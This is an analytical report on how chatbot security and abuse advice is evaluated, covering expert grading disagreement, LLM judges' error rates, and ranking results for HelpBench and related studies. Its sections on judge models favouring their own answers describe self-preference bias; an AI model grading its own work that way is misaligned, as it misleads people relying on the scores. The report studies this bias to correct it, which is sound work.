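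Some disagreements are slips. GPT's answers to the 900 end-user questions averaged about 335 words, and a tired grader can miss one sentence. Researchers can measure this by giving an expert some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without the earlier grades. We can't tell from HealthBench's data how often physicians contradict themselves, because none of them graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

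A team can often find the cause of a disagreement by asking each expert for a short reason and the passage that decided the grade. If one expert overlooked the passage the other relied on, the disagreement was due to an oversight. If both quote the same passage but understand the criterion differently, the criterion needs rewording. The team should then test the new wording on new answers, since experts who have just discussed an answer will probably agree about it however the rubric is worded.

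### What consensus grading gains and hides

In consensus grading, experts discuss their differences until they agree on one grade. Discussion helps because one expert may know that a menu has moved, and another may have noticed the warning in the last line. It also exposes unclear criteria before a judge model applies them to thousands of answers.

The final grade can look more certain than it is. A confident or senior expert may persuade a colleague to give up a correct grade. Two experts with the same training may also lack the same knowledge, and discussion won't reveal the gap. If the team keeps only the final grades, nobody can tell which answers the experts agreed on immediately and which they argued about for half an hour.

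In both HelpBench and the abuse study, the second expert saw the first expert's judgement before giving an opinion. This catches obvious mistakes, but people often accept a plausible grade that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so agreement is likely to be higher than if the two experts had worked separately.

A single agreed grade can also be unfair to graders who are later checked against it. Suppose experts split on 22.5% of cases, as in HealthBench, and then settle each one by discussion. A new grader, whether a person or a judge model, that matched every undisputed grade and half of the disputed ones would agree with the final grades 89% of the time. The other 11% would count as errors, even though one of the experts had originally given the same grade in each case.

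Evaluators can reduce these problems with little extra work by having the experts grade separately and calculating agreement from those grades before the experts discuss the answers. The evaluator keeps the grades from before and after the discussion, with a note of why any changed. If double grading all 450 HelpBench answers is too expensive, the team could double grade a sample of 100 that includes extra faulty and borderline answers.

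### Reporting a disputed criterion

If experts still disagree about an answer after discussing it, the evaluator should publish the disagreement instead of picking one grade. In the earlier example, both experts called two of the good chatbot's 100 answers unsafe, and they disagreed about another eight. The chatbot's rate of dangerous advice is therefore 2% if an answer counts as unsafe only when both experts call it unsafe, and 10% if one expert is enough.

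A third expert could grade the eight disputed answers at little cost. The evaluator should still report that the vote was two to one, because a majority of three people is weak evidence of what experts in general think. For advice that could lead to violence or the loss of an account, the evaluator could reasonably report every answer that any expert flagged, along with the reason.

When experts can't agree whether an answer meets a criterion in a weighted rubric, the simplest method is to calculate the score both ways. Suppose the criterion is worth 5 of the rubric's 40 points, the rubric has no negative points, and the answer has earned 28 of the other 35. Its score is 33 out of 40 (83%) if it meets the criterion and 28 out of 40 (70%) if it doesn't. The evaluator can report the range, or leave the criterion out and report 28 out of 35 (80%).

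The experts may instead disagree about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. One expert might give 5 points for telling users to remove spyware immediately, while another might deduct 5. Giving the answer half the points would represent neither view. It is better to score every chatbot under each position and report both results.

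## Can a language model do the grading?

A language model can do most of the grading when each criterion is whether an answer makes a particular statement. It is less reliable when a criterion requires judgement about tone or length, and judge models tend to favour their own answers. Evaluators use them anyway because there is so much to grade. HelpBench's 40,500 answers, at 11 to 14 criteria each, required roughly half a million yes-or-no decisions. An expert who spent 30 seconds on each decision would need about 4,000 hours.

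### How HelpBench's judge works

The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a fixed set of instructions. For each chatbot answer, it receives the user's question, the answer, the whole rubric and the grading rules, such as how "States that" differs from "States or implies that". For every criterion, it returns an explanation of up to 20 words, with a quotation where possible, and then a yes or no. Ordinary code adds up the points and turns them into a percentage.

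For the answer about the encrypted vault, the judge might quote "Your method is thorough" and return yes when asked whether the answer implies that the method is secure. The code would then award 0 of the 5 points for that criterion.

Meiklejohn and colleagues ran the judge at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable but doesn't make it accurate. In the medical test by Fox and colleagues, judges gave the same note the same verdict in 93% of repeated runs, even though they were close to chance at noticing omissions.

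Sending the whole rubric in one request is cheaper than sending the 14 criteria separately, but the criteria can affect each other's marks. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one criterion changes with the others in the request, even though the answer being graded stays the same. An evaluator who adds a criterion should therefore check whether the marks for the old ones have changed.

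HelpBench's judge also receives the points for each criterion, because the rule about putting important information first depends on them. This could influence its other decisions, since a "+5" or "−5" beside a criterion shows which verdict would raise the score. HealthBench doesn't give its judge the points. HelpBench could do the same if the judge graded the opening paragraph separately and the code applied the rule about order.

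### Tuning the judge against expert grades

For each of the 450 questions, the experts had graded one answer, taken at random from six of the 18 models. The team ran the judge on random subsets of the questions, read its explanations and rewrote the descriptions of the delivery criteria where its interpretation differed from theirs. They stopped when the judge's correlation with the experts no longer improved.

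Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The final prompt reached a correlation of 0.85 overall, 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on delivery criteria.

Meiklejohn and colleagues don't mention holding back any expert grades for a final test. If they tuned and tested the judge on the same 450 answers, the correlations are probably a little too high. The delivery figure is more doubtful than the factual one, because the team was rewriting the delivery descriptions to match these grades. Tuning the prompt on 300 answers and reporting the correlation on the other 150 would have been safer. Holding back every answer from one model would be a harder test, and relevant because experts had graded no answers from 12 of the 18 models.

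The delivery correlation may also depend heavily on one of the six models, Qwen 3, which met 86% of the negative delivery criteria in the main test. None of the other five met more than 38%. A judge that did little more than distinguish Qwen 3's answers from the rest could still achieve a respectable correlation, so the correlation for the other five models alone would be more informative.

### What correlation misses

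Suppose an expert and a judge model score four answers as follows.

| Answer | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 65% |
| C | 70% | 80% |
| D | 85% | 95% |

The judge ranks the answers correctly, and the correlation is exactly 1, but it scores every answer 10 points too high. This raises the average from 62.5% to 72.5% and leaves only one answer, instead of two, below 65%, the threshold HelpBench uses for poor responses.

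The average signed error (the judge's score minus the expert's) would reveal this bias. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports it alongside kappa and other measures. But the average can be near zero because errors cancel out. In HelpBench, for example, a judge that marks criteria as met too readily awards too many points for positive criteria and too few for negative ones.

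To catch this, an evaluator needs two error rates for each criterion. The false-accept rate is how often the judge marks the criterion as met when the expert marks it as unmet, and the false-reject rate is how often the judge marks it as unmet when the expert marks it as met. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against replacing these rates with a single reliability figure for the whole rubric.

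*MAM-AI* (2026), a report on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares judge models with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench marks and shows how misleading a single figure can be. The overall agreement in the table covers only cases where the physicians agreed with each other.

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" |
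|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement with the physicians, but it accepted more than half of the criteria they marked as unmet. GPT-5 had the lowest overall agreement but was the best at recognising unmet criteria. The project chose gpt-oss-120b, whose share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'.

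For security advice, the better judge may depend on the criterion. GPT-5 rarely gives an answer credit for something it lacks, which is useful when checking for essential warnings. But if it were equally strict with negative criteria, where a "no" means the answer is safe, it would miss about 30% of dangerous statements.

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do. HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians, which *EvidenceAgentBench* describes as close to the agreement between physicians. On a small set of English cases, the graders in *JHealthBench-L* reached about 0.67, compared with 0.73 between physicians. HelpBench hasn't published comparable figures for each criterion, but it has released the expert grades, so others can calculate them.

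### When judges grade their own answers

Kim and colleagues first used GPT 5.5 as their only judge and found that it gave its own answers the highest average score. They then added Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 and averaged the three judges' scores. Each score below covers 2,700 answers and is on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model that wrote the answers | Claude 4.7 as judge | Gemini 3.1 as judge | GPT 5.5 as judge | Average |
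|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.27 | 9.04 | 8.71 (own) | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.20 | 9.11 (own) | 8.24 | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.24 (own) | 8.84 | 8.32 | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.49 | 8.37 | 7.85 | 7.90 |
| Llama 4 | 6.34 | 6.84 | 6.94 | 6.71 |

Gemini 3.1 also gave its own answers the highest average, while Claude 4.7 rated GPT 5.5's highest. Averaging reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it, because three of the models still get a third of their score from their own grading.

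Leaving out each model's score for itself isn't enough either, because some judges are more lenient than others. Gemini 3.1 is the most lenient, so the other models would still benefit from its scores while Gemini would not. Without self-scores, Claude 4.7 would average 8.58 and Gemini 3.1 would average 8.22.

The following correction is this report's own, calculated from the scores in Kim and colleagues' table. Claude, Gemini and GPT all graded the answers from Qwen 3 and Llama 4, so no judge was grading its own answers. Claude's scores for these two models average 6.92, Gemini's 7.61 and GPT's 7.40, and the overall average is 7.31. Claude is therefore 0.39 points stricter than average, while Gemini is 0.30 more lenient and GPT 0.09 more lenient. The next table adjusts each judge's remaining scores by its difference from the average.

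| Model | First outside judge | Second outside judge | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Claude: 8.27 + 0.39 = 8.66 | Gemini: 9.04 − 0.30 = 8.74 | 8.70 |
| Claude 4.7 | Gemini: 8.84 − 0.30 = 8.54 | GPT: 8.32 − 0.09 = 8.23 | 8.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Claude: 8.20 + 0.39 = 8.59 | GPT: 8.24 − 0.09 = 8.15 | 8.37 |

GPT 5.5 stays first, and Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 are about level. Fitting one quality value per model and one leniency value per judge to all 12 outside scores gives almost the same result, with quality values of 8.65, 8.41 and 8.40. The order of the last two depends on how the judges' leniency is estimated. Estimating it from Qwen 3 alone puts Gemini ahead of Claude by 0.08, while estimating it from Llama 4 alone puts Claude ahead by 0.11. GPT 5.5 is first in both cases.

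The correction also changes which judge looks most biased. Gemini 3.1 scored itself about 0.4 points higher than its leniency and the other judges' scores would predict. Claude 4.7 scored itself about 0.2 points higher than predicted, even though it ranked GPT 5.5 first. GPT 5.5's score for itself was almost exactly as predicted. A judge's ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether it favours itself, since a judge that ranks itself first may have written the best answers.

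### How strong is self-preference?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

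In that test, the judges saw the answers without the writers' names. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard. A judge may favor a familiar style or answers that meet standards it shares with the writer.

Leniency also complicated these scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points (out of 5) lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher because it was even stricter with other models' answers. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished their comparison with physicians, so their results show how the judges differ but not which is right.

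A rubric of five broad criteria made no difference in that study. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for bias but don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models on criteria that a program can check, and measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met in its own work, compared with work by unrelated models.

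On simple writing instructions such as "no commas", most judges graded their own answers only slightly more leniently than others' answers, and the difference was statistically significant for just two judges. On computer code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code. It was also the most accurate judge of code, at 97%, but its few mistakes still tended to favour its own work.

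GPT-5 scored its own HealthBench answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after correction for its general leniency. The Llama models showed no self-preference. Self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on questions about communication and emergency referrals. The nearest equivalents in security advice are false reassurance, tone and warnings about escalation, so model judges may be most biased on the criteria where impartiality matters most.

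### A tested family that also writes the rubric

In HelpBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the questions and drafted rubrics that the experts could start from, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, and three Gemini models were among those tested. Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Google. This doesn't prove that the scores favour Gemini, and GPT 5.0 came first with 87%. But Gemini 3 Flash tied with Claude Opus 4.6 at 84%, so a bias towards Gemini of even one or two points would affect their ranking.

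The released expert grades can be used to estimate the judge's self-preference. About 75 of the 450 graded answers should be from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the estimate is how much more the judge overrates these than the others. If its error on individual answers typically varies by about 10 points, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 points. That is enough to detect a bonus like GPT-5's, but not the smaller bonus that could explain a tie.

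Regrading a sample with a judge from a model family outside the test would be more direct, but such a judge is hard to find because HelpBench tested seven families, including most of the strongest models. A reasonable substitute is to use two or three judges from different families, exclude each judge's scores for its own family, and correct for leniency.

That correction can't remove bias from the rubric. In the Carnegie Mellon study, GPT 5.5 Pro and Claude 4.7 drafted the checklists, so points that both tend to mention were likely to become checklist items, which GPT 5.5 and Claude 4.7 would then satisfy. Gemini 3.1 did not help draft them. This might explain some of GPT 5.5's lead over Gemini, though Claude had the same advantage and gained no clear lead.

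Human reviewers can reduce this bias by adding what the drafts lack. Running the drafting model for longer probably isn't an adequate substitute. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, more computation doesn't resolve the systematic faults in model-written rubrics, which may do more harm than no rubric.

Evaluators can measure this bias by recording who proposed each criterion. If GPT 5.5 beats its rivals on criteria that GPT drafted but not on criteria that people added, its lead probably comes from the checklist.

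### Why more judges may not help

A panel of judges usually makes fewer mistakes than one judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families matched or improved on its members' accuracy and reduced self-preference, but didn't eliminate it.

Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. Ansari and colleagues found that, for otherwise comparable answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. If all the judges on a panel favor long answers, averaging their rankings won't remove that bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that a different, cheaper kind of model was "wrong in the same places", to quote the paper's subtitle.

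Agreement between judge models is weak evidence that their grades are correct. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which breaking broad ratings into yes-or-no questions raised agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45, but notes that this figure isn't corrected for chance. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human grades made judge models agree more with each other but not with people. If an evaluator rewrites a criterion until three models agree, all three may still be misapplying it in the same way.

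### Testing a judge on missing advice

With a rubric, the judge doesn't have to work out what is missing, which probably helps explain HelpBench's high correlation on factual criteria. Partial statements are still difficult to grade, though. Fox and colleagues removed facts from notes and tested whether eight judge designs marked the notes down. The best design scored 0.69 when every trace of a fact was gone, 0.61 when a fragment remained, and 0.53 when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, where 0.5 is chance. Checking facts one by one didn't solve the problem in the last case.

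Security answers often contain ambiguous warnings. "Be careful when you remove spyware" sounds like a warning about a violent partner, but a reader could take it as advice about protecting their files. A language model judge might still accept it for a criterion that requires a warning about the partner's violence escalating.

Evaluators can test for this with pairs of answers. They take an answer that meets the criterion, delete the sentence that meets it and run the judge on both versions. Only that mark should change. They then replace the sentence with a vague one, such as the remark about being careful, and check that the judge still marks the criterion as unmet. For negative criteria, they add a dangerous sentence instead of removing a useful one. Fifty such pairs would take an expert a day or two to write, and would show whether the judge detects the faults that matter most.

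### What to leave to a judge model

The evidence supports dividing the work by the kind of criterion.

| What the criterion checks | Example | Who should grade it |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement | Says that blocking is possible | Judge model, with a person checking a sample |
| An implied or partial statement | Implies that the user's method is secure | Judge model, with a person checking borderline answers |
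| An essential warning or dangerous claim | Warns that removing spyware may alert the ex | Judge model first, then a person for every apparent failure and a sample of the rest |
| Length and tone | Gives more information than the question warrants | Judge model only if its error rates are close to those between experts, otherwise people |
| A claim that the rubric doesn't mention | Says that abusers rarely visit shops at midday | A person with authoritative sources |
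| A menu path, link or phone number | Gives directions to a privacy setting | A live test |

A person has to check unexpected claims, such as the invented fact about abusers, because HelpBench's judge assesses answers only against the criteria it is given. A judge with web search could look up some of these claims, but it would then have to decide whether they are true, and expert grades from a test like HelpBench's wouldn't show how well it does that.

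For dangerous advice, checking a sample of the answers the judge called safe matters as much as checking the flagged ones, because the flagged answers don't include the dangerous ones it missed. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen answers that the judge called safe and finds no dangerous advice, the true rate among such answers is probably below 1%. A set of 40,000 such answers could still include up to 400 dangerous ones.

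## How well do chatbots score, and do they answer the same way twice?

The chatbots in the main tests usually gave good advice, but all of them sometimes gave bad advice, and they didn't always answer the same question the same way. On HelpBench, the 18 models averaged 82%. GPT 5.0 came first with 87%. The best models from the other six families scored between 80% and 84%, and Qwen 3 came last with 67%.

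Meiklejohn and colleagues wanted to imitate a person typing a question into a chatbot's website, so they used the "chat" version of each model where one existed and kept the default settings. They asked every question five times, which gave 2,250 answers per model and 40,500 in total.

A model's five scores on the same question had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points on average. Over 2,250 answers, variation of that size changes a model's overall score by about 0.2 points. A lead of one or two points is therefore unlikely to come from random variation in a model's answers, but it could still come from the choice of questions or from the judge. Such leads matter little to users. Claude Opus 4.6 scored one point higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro by two.

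The topic of the question made more difference.

| Topic | All 18 models | GPT 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 88% | 93% |
| Compromise | 83% | 90% |
| Harassment | 82% | 88% |
| Data concerns | 82% | 87% |
| Security tools | 81% | 85% |
| Platform actions | 81% | 89% |
| Accounts | 80% | 85% |
| Privacy tools | 79% | 86% |
| Moderation tools | 77% | 81% |

Scams may be the easiest topic because the same advice works for most of them: don't pay, don't click, and contact the company directly. Answers to questions about moderation tools often depend on one platform's rules. For example, one person who had complained to YouTube about a video of themselves asked whether to complain again after the uploader restricted it to channel members.

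A topic's average doesn't show how serious its failures are. The harassment topic has an ordinary score of 82%, but it includes the questions about abusive partners, where bad advice can get someone hurt.

### Newer versions were not always better

Except for Qwen, new versions of the same model changed the overall score by between −3 and +2 percentage points. Meiklejohn and colleagues conclude that models "are not substantially improving over time". The table shows what produced these small changes. A good answer meets positive criteria and avoids negative ones.

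| Older and newer version | Positive factual criteria met | Negative factual criteria met | Positive delivery criteria met | Negative delivery criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.20 | 89% → 79% | 9% → 13% | 84% → 91% | 34% → 29% |
| GPT 5.0 → GPT 5.3 | 85% → 82% | 7% → 7% | 82% → 92% | 14% → 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.6 | 77% → 75% | 9% → 8% | 85% → 80% | 18% → 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 → 3.2 | 82% → 83% | 11% → 11% | 85% → 86% | 38% → 34% |
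| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 84% → 85% | 9% → 8% | 88% → 91% | 34% → 32% |
| GLM 4.6 → 5.1 | 83% → 84% | 9% → 8% | 89% → 90% | 36% → 33% |
| Qwen 3 → 3.6 Plus | 83% → 88% | 12% → 7% | 92% → 91% | 86% → 34% |

Grok's overall score fell by three points, but the newer version left out about twice as much of what the experts wanted (21% of positive factual criteria, up from 11%) and made more false or harmful statements. Better delivery offset part of the loss. GPT 5.3 also left out slightly more than GPT 5.0, but it put the most important information first more often. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would miss these changes.

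### The worst answers

Across all the models, 14% of answers, or about one in seven, scored below 65%, though Meiklejohn and colleagues describe this as "1 in 10". The number of these low scores per model ranged from 156 of 2,250 answers for GPT 5.0 (7%) to 800 for Qwen 3 (36%). Without Qwen 3, the overall share would still be about 13%, or one in eight.

For every model, most scores were high and a minority were much lower. This pattern was strongest for GPT 5.3. After several good answers, a user may trust the next one too much, because nothing in a bad answer shows that it is bad.

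Asking a second chatbot may not help much either, because all 18 models averaged below 65% on the same 7% of questions. Those questions, about 32 in total, produced about 2,800 answers. If nearly all of those answers scored below 65%, they would make up about half of all answers that scored that low.

Accurate, safe advice can score below 65%. On the Tor question, an answer could get every fact right and still score 62% if it buried the main point and had all five delivery faults. Qwen 3 had most of these delivery faults in most of its answers, and many of its 800 low scores may therefore be for sound advice that was badly presented. An answer can also score above 65% and still lack a safety warning.

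Meiklejohn and colleagues also read low-scoring answers to see what had gone wrong. They found overlooked dangers, false reassurance, and remedies that cost far more than the problem justified. One model told a person with a suspected malware infection that the safest course was "to get rid of the device" before suggesting anything simpler.

Other answers recommended "shaming" a company on social media or tagging its support account. Meiklejohn and colleagues object that these tactics can't work for large numbers of people. That is a reasonable concern for platforms, but tagging a support account takes one locked-out user almost no effort and might work. A rubric that penalises this advice therefore measures something besides the user's own interest.

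They similarly criticise answers that helped people get around a ban. One model said that doing so might break the app's terms, "but that's between you and the app". The user does have something to lose here, because the platform may ban the new account too. Explaining this risk and how to appeal would be more useful than refusing to help or dismissing the risk.

Some models speculated about people they knew nothing about. When asked why someone had blocked the user, they guessed at that person's motives. One described a divorce as "contentious" when the user had only asked a security question. Models also advised users who seemed calm to be "hyper-vigilant". Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that such answers can feed rumination and anxiety. They give examples of these faults but don't count them, so it isn't clear which are common.

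### The Carnegie Mellon scores

Kim and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt from each model and had three judge models score the answers out of 10. A score of 7 or 8 means an answer is good but could be improved.

| Model | Average quality | Standard deviation | Prompts averaging at least 7 | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 0.87 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 1.10 | 94% | 94.4% |
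| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 1.25 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 1.65 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 2.06 | 47% | 97.4% |

GPT 5.5 averaged less than 7 on only about five of the 270 prompts, so it succeeded on about 98% of them. Each prompt's score is an average over ten answers, so a prompt can count as a success even if one of its answers was bad. For example, nine answers scoring 8 and one scoring 1 would average 7.3. GPT 5.5 was also one of the judges, but it still ranks first after a correction for self-preference.

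The gap between the commercial models and the other two partly reflects how Kim and colleagues ran them. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 could search the web and reason before answering, as they do by default. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the team ran them on its own four GPUs without web search. Llama 4's 47% is therefore a poor guide to what larger open-weight models could do. This test and HelpBench used different Qwen 3 models, so their Qwen 3 results aren't comparable.

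As in HelpBench, most models did best on scams and other forms of manipulation. They did worst on platform rules and online harassment. In some prompts in those two categories, users ask for help breaking rules, such as unblocking websites on a school laptop, so a low score there can mean the model helped too readily.

Kim and colleagues found that factual errors were the most common problem in the lowest-scoring answers. These errors often occurred on questions that depend on one precise fact, such as whether a product has a particular feature.

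### Measuring consistency

A good average score is less reassuring if the chatbot gives the same person different answers on different days. To measure consistency, Kim and colleagues compared the ten answers to each prompt with one another, giving 45 pairs per prompt.

The researchers compared supporting sentences from the answers rather than whole answers. The judge models had copied out these sentences for each checklist item while grading. The researchers combined them into one list per answer and removed exact duplicates. For each pair of lists, a smaller language model then estimated how far the statements in one entailed those in the other, and vice versa. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The researchers averaged the results for all 45 pairs and counted a prompt as consistently answered if the average was above 0.5.

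A measure of similar wording would be less suitable, because "HTTPS makes a site safe" and "HTTPS doesn't make a site safe" use almost the same words but contradict each other. Kim and colleagues tried entailment and two similarity measures on 50 pairs of answers, and entailment matched their own judgement best.

Their main example of a contradiction is a pair of answers Claude 4.7 gave to a user who asks whether HTTPS means a site is safe. Each answer scored at least 9. One said HTTPS guarantees that the connection is encrypted and that the site has a certificate for the domain it claims to be. The other said HTTPS means only that the connection is encrypted.

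The first answer is more accurate. But both included a warning that a site with HTTPS can still be a scam and advice to check the domain name, so the contradiction would probably not change what the user did.

A difference in detail can matter more than a contradiction. When asked twice for the usual file permissions on Linux, Gemini 3.1 gave the same defaults both times, but only one answer added stricter settings for private files. Someone who got the other answer might leave private files readable by the computer's other users. Both examples come from outside the 270 prompts, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

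The threshold of 0.5 is also fairly lenient. If seven of the ten answers agree and the other three all say the opposite, 24 of the 45 pairs agree (21 among the seven and 3 among the three). If agreement scores 1 and contradiction scores 0, the average is 0.53, and the prompt counts as consistently answered even though three users in ten would get the opposite advice. A split of six to four gives 0.47 and would count as inconsistent.

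Llama 4's results suggest that this may matter in practice. It was consistent on all 30 prompts about platform rules. But when users wanted to get around a restriction, it gave them a method in only one, three or five of its ten answers, depending on the judge. Either the answers differed in an important way that the measure didn't detect, or the judges marked similar answers differently.

### Consistent but wrong

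Llama 4 had the lowest quality but was the most consistent model by a tiny margin, passing on 263 prompts to GPT 5.5's 262. Quality and consistency need separate reporting because a chatbot that repeats the same mistake every time is still consistent.

Kim and colleagues don't establish why Llama 4 was so consistent. Its lack of web search doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation, because Qwen 3 also lacked web search and was the least consistent. Web search might still make other models' answers vary, since they could find different pages each time. Llama 4's answers may also have contained fewer specific claims, which would leave less to contradict.

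HelpBench measures consistency by how much the score changes when a chatbot answers the same question again. Scores typically vary by eight percentage points, or about 3.4 points on the 43-point vault rubric, which is roughly the value of one medium-sized criterion. Two answers can contradict each other and still get the same score, or get different scores because one is longer, so consistency of score and consistency of content have to be measured separately.

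Meiklejohn and colleagues also report that models did better on topics where their answers were more consistent, but this may misread their own analysis. They found a strong negative correlation (−0.73) between each topic's average score and the range covered by the middle half of its scores. However, their chart of these ranges uses each question's average over its five answers, so the ranges seem to show how much the questions in a topic differed in difficulty, not how much repeated answers differed.

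Reporting how often each essential warning appears would be more useful for safety. If a chatbot warns about a violent partner in 80% of its answers, one user in five gets no warning. There is only a 33% chance that all five answers in a test like HelpBench would contain the warning, and an evaluator who asked once could easily conclude that the chatbot always gives it or never does.

### The abuse study's 86%

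The headline figure was much worse in the study of technology-facilitated abuse. Prakash and colleagues rated 86% of answers imperfect, though one small omission was enough for that rating. GPT-4o did best on accuracy and safety, but the researchers still rated 54% of its answers unsafe. Aimee had the highest share of unsafe answers (74%), and 88% of its answers were incomplete.

Aimee and Ruth did no better overall than the general-purpose GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o answered 139 questions and the others only 43 each. With 43 answers, the margin of error on a percentage can be as large as 15 points.

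In their introduction, Prakash and colleagues also say that 81% of answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. The 81% probably excludes answers whose only fault was in safety, and the 60% is probably the share rated unsafe. If so, these two figures and the earlier one all describe the same ratings.

The models are old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude version from February 2025, and the researchers didn't use models that reason before answering. In September 2025, Tabassum and colleagues used free public websites to test newer chatbots: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the specialised chatbots Ruth and HopeChat. Each answered 50 questions from people who had experienced such abuse, and 19.6% of the 250 answers contained damaging guidance.

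Tabassum and colleagues counted an answer as damaging if it recommended something that could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as immediately blocking the abuser or destroying a tracker. Merely incomplete answers didn't count. Because the definitions are so different, the 86% and 20% figures don't show a fall.

Their study also compared chatbots with web pages and Reddit threads. It found damaging guidance in 17.3% of the relevant web pages found through Google and 13.3% of the relevant Reddit threads. The Reddit figure represents only four of 30 threads, and the difference between chatbots and web pages is well within the margin of error. So these chatbots weren't clearly safer or more dangerous than a web search.

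### Why the headline figures don't conflict

The same set of answers could have an average score of 82%, a success rate of 98% and a failure rate of 86%. Suppose that 14 of 100 answers are perfect and the other 86 each lose about 21% of the available points for an omission or a long-winded passage. The average is then 82%, and the failure rate is 86% if every imperfect answer counts as a failure. A judge who gives 7 out of 10 to any good but improvable answer could easily pass 98 of the 100.

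The studies also differ in what they tested.

| | HelpBench | Carnegie Mellon | Abuse study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 450 reworded Reddit posts | 270 logged prompts | 139 questions about abuse by a partner |
| Models | 18, including GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 5, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Ruth and Aimee |
| Web search | Not reported | On for the three commercial models | Not reported |
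| What the figure measures | Average share of points earned, including points for avoiding mistakes | Share of prompts averaging at least 7 out of 10 | Share of answers with any fault in accuracy, completeness or safety |
| Headline | 82% for all models | 98% for the best model | 86% imperfect for all models |

HelpBench's formula makes its figure look higher because even an empty reply earns points. The Carnegie Mellon figure is also for the best of five models, while the other two figures cover every model tested. A fairer comparison with HelpBench's 82% would also include Llama 4's 47%.

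Questions about abusive partners are probably harder than average, but that may explain only part of the gap. On HelpBench, answers to harassment questions, some of which involve abusive partners, scored no lower than answers overall. The strict pass mark and the older models probably explain much of the rest. Grading one set of answers by all three methods would show how much of the gap depends on the pass mark alone.

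### Results for newer models

The leading models of December 2026 are all newer than the ones in these studies, so the rankings can't be used to choose a chatbot now. Newer models may well score higher, but Grok 4.20's results show that a new version can also get worse, so each one needs to be tested.

Anyone can run HelpBench on a new model, because Google's public repository, *Help-seeking and help-giving*, contains the questions, rubrics, judge instructions, scoring code and expert grades. The repository has no leaderboard, and there don't seem to be any published HelpBench results for the newest models.

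A new score is comparable with the old 82% only if the new judge is as strict as the old one. An evaluator who replaces Gemini 2.5 Pro should first run the new judge on the 450 answers that experts graded. If the new judge scores those answers five points higher than the experts did on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them two points higher, then three points of any apparent improvement may come from the change of judge.

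In *AI can answer almost anything but can it spot a scam*, the security company F-Secure used a third AI model to grade 840 answers that two AI assistants gave to scam scenarios. The company reports that both assistants did well on the main measures and that the model's grades agreed strongly with people's. F-Secure tested only scams, a topic that also had high scores in HelpBench and the Carnegie Mellon study.

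In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7% (about 50) contained malicious links to sites that attackers controlled. HelpBench's judge does not open the links in an answer, so an answer that sends the user to a fake login page could still get a high score.

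## Do people who follow a high-scoring answer end up safer?

Nobody knows yet. The researchers who produced the scores graded chatbots' answers and didn't check what happened to people who followed them.

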